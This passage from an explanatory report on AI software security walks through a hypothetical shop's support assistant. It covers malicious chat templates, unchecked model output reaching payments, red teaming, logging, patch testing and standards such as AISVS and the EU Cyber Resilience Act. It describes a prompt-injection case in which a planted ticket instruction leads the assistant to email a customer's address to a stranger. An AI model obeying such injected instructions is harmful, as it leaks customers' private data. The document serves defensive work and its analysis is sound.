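Many models also come with a chat template, a short text file that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the form the model expects. Templates can contain expressions that the server evaluates. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in the web interface LoLLMs, which fetched a chat template from a remote source and processed it with the template engine Jinja2, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine. Accepting only safetensors files would not have protected the shop from this flaw.

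A sensible rule for the shop would cover everything in the download. The shop would accept weights only in the safetensors format, refuse any Python code, and process templates in a restricted mode. It should also record a cryptographic hash of each file it approves, which is a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes. The server can then refuse a file that someone has replaced since approval, but the hash does not show that the original file was safe.

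### Analysing the code

Automated code analysis can look for unchecked paths from a source to a sink, but usually the developers or the tool's makers have to specify what counts as a source. Web forms and uploaded files are standard choices. Consider a simplified version of the refund code:

`reply = model(prompt)`
`amount = reply["amount"]`
`pay(order, amount)`

If the tool's rules do not list the model call as a source, the tool treats `reply` as the program's own data and reports nothing. Once the shop adds the call to the list, the tool can warn that untrusted data reaches `pay` without a check. The shop should also list the results of document searches and tool calls as sources.

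According to Wang and colleagues, this is harder for model files than for web forms because a form field is easy to specify as a source, while a program may fetch models from many remote places through many different functions. They therefore argue that developers should treat remote models as untrusted input. They also think developers overestimate how much input filters and the model's own training protect them, which may be why so few write a rule for model output.

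Code analysis finds real flaws but can miss many, so a clean result is weak evidence that software is secure. InfraScope, the set of AI agents that Dong and colleagues built, found new flaws in several projects, including the agent framework OpenClaw. However, it missed 45 of the 69 real flaws that the tools in its benchmark collectively found.

Finding one flaw is also a good reason to look for more in the same project. Dong and colleagues point to over 17 variants of SQL injection in different database modules of LlamaIndex. If the shop finds an unchecked value in its refund tool, it should probably check the email tool the same day, since the same people wrote both.

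### Listing the parts

An inventory of its software components lets the shop find out quickly whether a newly published flaw affects it. The inventory is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists every component in a program and how the components depend on each other. A scanner compares the component names and versions in the SBOM with vulnerability databases.

The list has to include dependencies several levels down. The vLLM flaw that let an attacker take over a server with a malicious video was in an image decoder from another project, which the shop would never have installed by name. A list with only "vLLM" on it would still have worked once vLLM published its own warning, but with a full list the shop could have matched the decoder's warning too.

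AI systems also have parts that are not software packages. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* recommends listing training and test data, model parameters, model inputs and outputs, and "augmentation data", meaning text the application automatically inserts into the prompt. For the shop, this would include the system prompt and the refund policy. If someone finds a false passage in the policy, the inventory should show which assistants read that document.

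Missing information in vulnerability records limits what an inventory can do. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's advisories list the affected package, versions, severity and type of weakness, but have no field for whether an attack involves a model. In their example, the advisory for a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing library, correctly labels it as code injection, but that label doesn't show that the attack works through prompt templates and generated text. Someone at the shop therefore has to read each advisory to learn whether the assistant's tool permissions would limit the damage.

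Shifat and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, in which more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public. With an inventory, the shop would have known that it was vulnerable, but without a fix it would have had to switch off the feature or block access to it.

An inventory of software components works well for known flaws in shared components, which account for most entries in vulnerability databases. It misses mistakes in an organization's own code and doesn't detect ports left open.

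### Attacking the assistant before release

Penetration testers try to break into a system as an attacker would, within agreed limits. AI red teams usually focus on making the model misbehave. The shop needs both. A penetration tester might find that the page listing staff refunds has no login but never try submitting a malicious ticket. A red team might get the model to request a refund for someone else's order and count this as a success, even though the payments code would have blocked it.

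The most useful test follows an attack through to its effect, as the controlled experiments do. A test of the refund feature would check whether money moved in a simulated payments system when it should not have. Chang and colleagues intend their list of objectives partly to help choose such tests.

Models behave differently from one run to the next, so a test's reliability depends partly on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a team would need 299 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once if it works 1 percent of the time, and 2,995 if it works 0.1 percent of the time. A consultant who tries 20 injections by hand and sees all of them fail has shown only that the success rate is probably below about 14 percent. But a skilled consultant will choose better attacks than a random sample, so 20 good attempts may reveal more than repeating a public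 attack 299 times.

Red teaming is very good at finding weaknesses but much worse at ruling them out, because the next attacker may think of something the testers did not. In the Gray Swan contest, participants found successful attacks against every model they tried.

Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Of the 529 published flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, 300 (56.7 percent) had a fix available. Most were reported through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, so they are a rough guide to what happens after a penetration test. A company that has paid for its own test may fix a larger share. But a private test report can go unread without outsiders knowing, whereas they can see when an open-source project ignores a published flaw.

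### Keeping logs that explain an attack

Suppose the refund feature is live and a customer complains that a stranger has their home address. An investigator at the shop could work backwards:

1. The email log shows a message that contained the address, along with an identifier for the run of the assistant that sent it.
2. The record of that run shows the call to the email tool, the recipient, and the manager under whose identity the assistant was working.
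3. The stored prompt shows which tickets the assistant had read, and one of them contains an instruction to send out addresses.
4. The ticket record shows which account submitted it and when.
5. A search for the same wording in other prompts shows who else may have lost data.

This works only if the same identifier appears in every record. Without it, the investigator would have to match emails to tickets by time, which is difficult when one summary includes a hundred tickets. The run record should also include the model and system prompt versions, and the result of each permission check, because without that result nobody could tell whether the check had passed or had never run.

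The logs need protection too, since stored prompts contain personal data and sometimes passwords. The shop could let only a few people read the prompts. It could also log the identifiers and hashes of policy documents instead of full copies, provided that it preserves the originals.

RAND lists missing audit trails among the common failures of high-risk systems but gives no figures. Poor logging may partly explain why some organisations in IBM's 2025 survey did not know whether they had had an AI breach, though some respondents may not have asked the security team. Logs shorten the investigation after a theft but do not prevent the first one. An alert on repeated refused tool calls might prevent another.

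### Why some patches fail

Wang and colleagues examined 300 published fixes and found that 24 (8 percent) failed to remove the vulnerability. Of the 58 flaws involved, including those that recurred because of the failed fixes, 27 were path traversal and 15 were forms of injection.

MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, had a path-traversal flaw that let attackers delete files outside the permitted folder. MLflow checked each path for steps up the folder tree but missed steps written in the character codes that web addresses allow. The developers patched this, but the new version could decode a path more than once, so an attacker could hide the steps from the check by encoding them twice. Wang and colleagues recommend working out the path's final form, accounting for symbolic links (files that point to other locations), and then comparing it with a list of allowed folders.

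A LlamaIndex component ran Python code written by a model. Its developers added a filter that rejected suspicious patterns, such as names containing underscores, which many Python attacks use. Another researcher then found an attack that needed no underscores. In both projects, the first patch blocked the attack in the original report but did not make the dangerous operation safe.

### Testing a patch twice

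Ma and colleagues measured how well AI tools repair such flaws. They used 116 vulnerabilities, 41 of which need a model in the attack chain. They tested 20 configurations, combining each of five repair programs with each of four models. Two of the programs work only with Python, so they received fewer of the vulnerabilities.

A repair counted only if it passed two sets of tests. The security tests included several variants of each attack. Ma and colleagues kept a variant if it worked on the vulnerable version of the software and the official fix blocked it. The function tests checked ordinary use, and both the vulnerable and fixed versions had to pass them. The two sets contained 429 security tests and 411 function tests, or between three and four of each per flaw.

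All 20 configurations did worse on the flaws that involve a model, repairing 25.8 percent of them on average, compared with about 36.6 percent of the others. The best configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Repair rates were highest for flaws in how software parses model output, at about 55 percent on average, but there were only three of these. Flaws in which software runs model-written code came next, at about 34 percent, perhaps because the dangerous line is easy to find. Fifteen configurations repaired none of the flaws in how software displays model output, but there were at most four of these to try.

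One reason for the difference may be that flaws involving a model need larger fixes. Their median official fix changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws. The software projects also differ. When Ma and colleagues controlled for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, the odds of a successful repair were still 40 to 44 percent lower for flaws that involve a model. When they controlled for all the factors together, the odds were only 22 percent lower.

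The gap may also be shrinking. With GPT-5.2-Codex, three of the five repair programs did only one to three percentage points worse on flaws that involve a model than on other flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex repaired about 36 percent of the flaws that involve a model on average, compared with 10 percent for the older GPT-4o. Newer models are now available and would probably do better.

The failures show why a patch needs both kinds of test. Ma and colleagues report that 72.3 percent of generated patches passed only one kind, but their own counts give this share only if the successful patches are left out (339 of 469). Adding the 201 successful repairs makes 670 patches:

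| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the attacks and kept the software working | 201 | 30.0% |
| Kept the software working but left an attack open | 219 | 32.7% |
| Blocked the attacks but broke ordinary use | 120 | 17.9% |
| Failed in other ways, such as not building | 130 | 19.4% |

A developer who ran only the function tests would have accepted 420 of these patches, and 219 of them (52 percent) would still have been exploitable. With only the security tests, the developer would have accepted 321, of which 120 (37 percent) broke existing functionality. A patch that breaks ordinary use is also a security problem, because customers complain and the company switches it off.

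For the refund tool, a security test might request a refund on another customer's order, first with the plain order number and then with the number in a different format or hidden in a list. The function tests would refund the customer's own order, a partly delivered order and a gift. As in the experiment, the shop could also feed fixed malicious output to the code behind the model instead of calling a live model. In the experiment, this meant that the same patch gave the same result every time.

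However, the method would have excluded any attack that also defeated the official fix. About one in 12 fixes failed in the set that Wang and colleagues studied, so some patches in the top row of the table may still leave the software vulnerable.

### What the standards require

Several organisations have turned these practices into formal requirements, which differ in legal force and in how a company can show that it meets them:

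| Document | What it asks for | Proof it accepts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | 191 security requirements at three levels | Testing, inspection or audit | Stable and voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure practices for developing AI models | No certificate of its own | Published in 2024 |
| NIST control overlays | Existing security controls adapted to five uses of AI | Organisations choose what applies | In development |
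| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles over five stages of a system's life | Depends on who requests it | European Standard since January 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates, a component list and incident reports | Self-assessment for most products, outside assessment for some | Reporting in force, other duties from December 2027 |

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most specific about software. It recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, which would include the shop's assistant. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, its requirements for agents include spending limits, human approval for high-impact actions, runtime permission checks, and a way to stop the agent. For connections through the Model Context Protocol, the standard requires the system to check access tokens on every request and screen tool responses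 for injections. A March 2026 copy of OWASP's *Preface* excludes requirements that nobody could verify objectively.

The preface also limits the standard to risks specific to AI and excludes general application security. This is a large omission for a company that uses only this standard, because Wang and colleagues classified 81.5 percent of flaws in AI software as traditional. Such a company would also need OWASP's older standard for web applications. In September 2026, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated project about enforcing limits while an agent runs.

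The American standards agency NIST is still adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. It named the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned overlays cover assistants based on language models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The newest document on the project's page, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is an outline for predictive AI, which would not help the shop that has a support assistant.

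The overlays will draw on SP 800-218A, NIST's secure-development profile for AI. NIST (2025) also proposed mapping the catalogue's controls to that profile's practices, "resources pending". Organisations can choose how many of the overlays' suggestions to use, so companies that have "followed NIST" may differ widely in how much they have done.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, released the standard EN 304 223 on January 14 (ETSI, 2026). It covers secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life for systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. An accompanying guide works through several examples, including a company's customer chatbot, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in the approval process. The standard is meant to support the EU's AI Act, but a joint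 committee of two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will underpin that law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only law among these. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The EU adopted it partly because manufacturers provided security updates too rarely and inconsistently.

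Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces two central rules of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, that products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, unless a business customer agrees otherwise, with secure default settings. The second rule covers the mistake in TorchServe, which opened its management port to every network by default.

Whether the Act applies to the support assistant may depend on whether customers use it in a browser or in an installed app. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Act does not cover standalone web applications that people reach only through a browser, or software that a company writes for its own internal use. But a shopping app that customers install on their phones is a product. If the app has a support chat that depends on an assistant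 the shop designed, the assistant probably counts as "remote data processing" and becomes part of the product.

Most products, including ordinary shopping apps, fall into a default class that manufacturers can assess themselves. Firewalls and the programs that run containers need an outside assessment. Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. These duties begin on December 11, 2027.

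Reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, with deadlines set out in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. If the shop learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its app, it would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The shop would file these reports through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

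NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the duty covers flaws in third-party components, once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected. The duty also covers products already on sale. The shop could hardly meet a 24-hour deadline without an inventory of the components it uses and logs of what happened.

The Act reaches open-source projects less directly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that free software is generally not "placed on the market" if nobody charges for it or otherwise makes money from it. A company that builds such software into a product must check its components. Much of the flawed software in the vulnerability databases is free and open source, so the Act will often affect it only through companies that build it into their products.

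### Compliance and security

Security staff often object that checklists show compliance, not security. For example, one AISVS requirement reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The shop could replace the assistant's database password every night and pass, even if each new password gave access to every customer's records. A separate requirement covers permissions, but an auditor could approve the written rule without trying to bypass it. The list also can't cover the shop's particular mistakes, such as showing model output on a staff page without encoding it.

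Defenders of the standards reply that the problem is weak proof that controls work. Beard argues that governance documents alone do not provide this proof, and considers AISVS useful because it requires technical evidence. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security testing, but the argument still holds. An auditor learns much more from the results of the 25 permission tests than from asking whether the shop has an access policy.

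Similarly, under the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, as Orrick describes it, manufacturers must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, rather than simply repeat the same ones at intervals. They must also judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not against their own tolerance for risk or the cost of a fix. The guidance isn't binding, and most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, so much of its effect depends on how often the authorities check.

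The objection seems right about attacks that adapt and about a system's overall safety, but it is less convincing for ordinary omissions. Attackers have repeatedly exploited missing logins, missing ownership checks and default passwords, and testing each item on a list is a good way to catch these. Comparing breaches at similar companies with and without a standard such as AISVS would provide better evidence than either argument, though companies that adopt standards early are probably more careful in other ways too.

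### Matching practices to failures

In the table, "strong" means tests or known attacks show directly how the practice finds or stops the failure. "Moderate" means the practice finds or stops the failure but with many gaps, and "weak" means the evidence is mainly reasoning or hindsight. The ratings don't measure how many breaches a practice prevents.

| Failure | Practice | Strength of evidence |
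|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text and private data share a prompt | Threat modelling at trust boundaries | Weak: mostly hindsight from known attacks |
| A customer opens someone else's order | Permission checks, tested without the model | Strong for each check |
| A model file runs commands | Safetensors, no remote code, restricted templates | Strong for weights, which are only part of the download |
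| Model output reaches a database or payment unchecked | Code analysis that treats output as untrusted | Moderate: finds real flaws and misses many |
| A shared component has a known flaw | Inventory and prompt updates | Moderate: needs a published record and a working fix |
| An injected instruction causes a harmful action | Penetration testing and red teaming | Strong for finding weaknesses, weak for ruling them out |
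| Nobody can explain a leak | Linked logs of sources, prompts, outputs and tool calls | Weak: a clear mechanism but little measurement |
| A patch leaves a hole or breaks a feature | Security variants and function tests together | Strong: half of the generated patches passed only one kind |
| A team forgets a basic control | A standard that demands test results | Weak: no comparison of breach rates |
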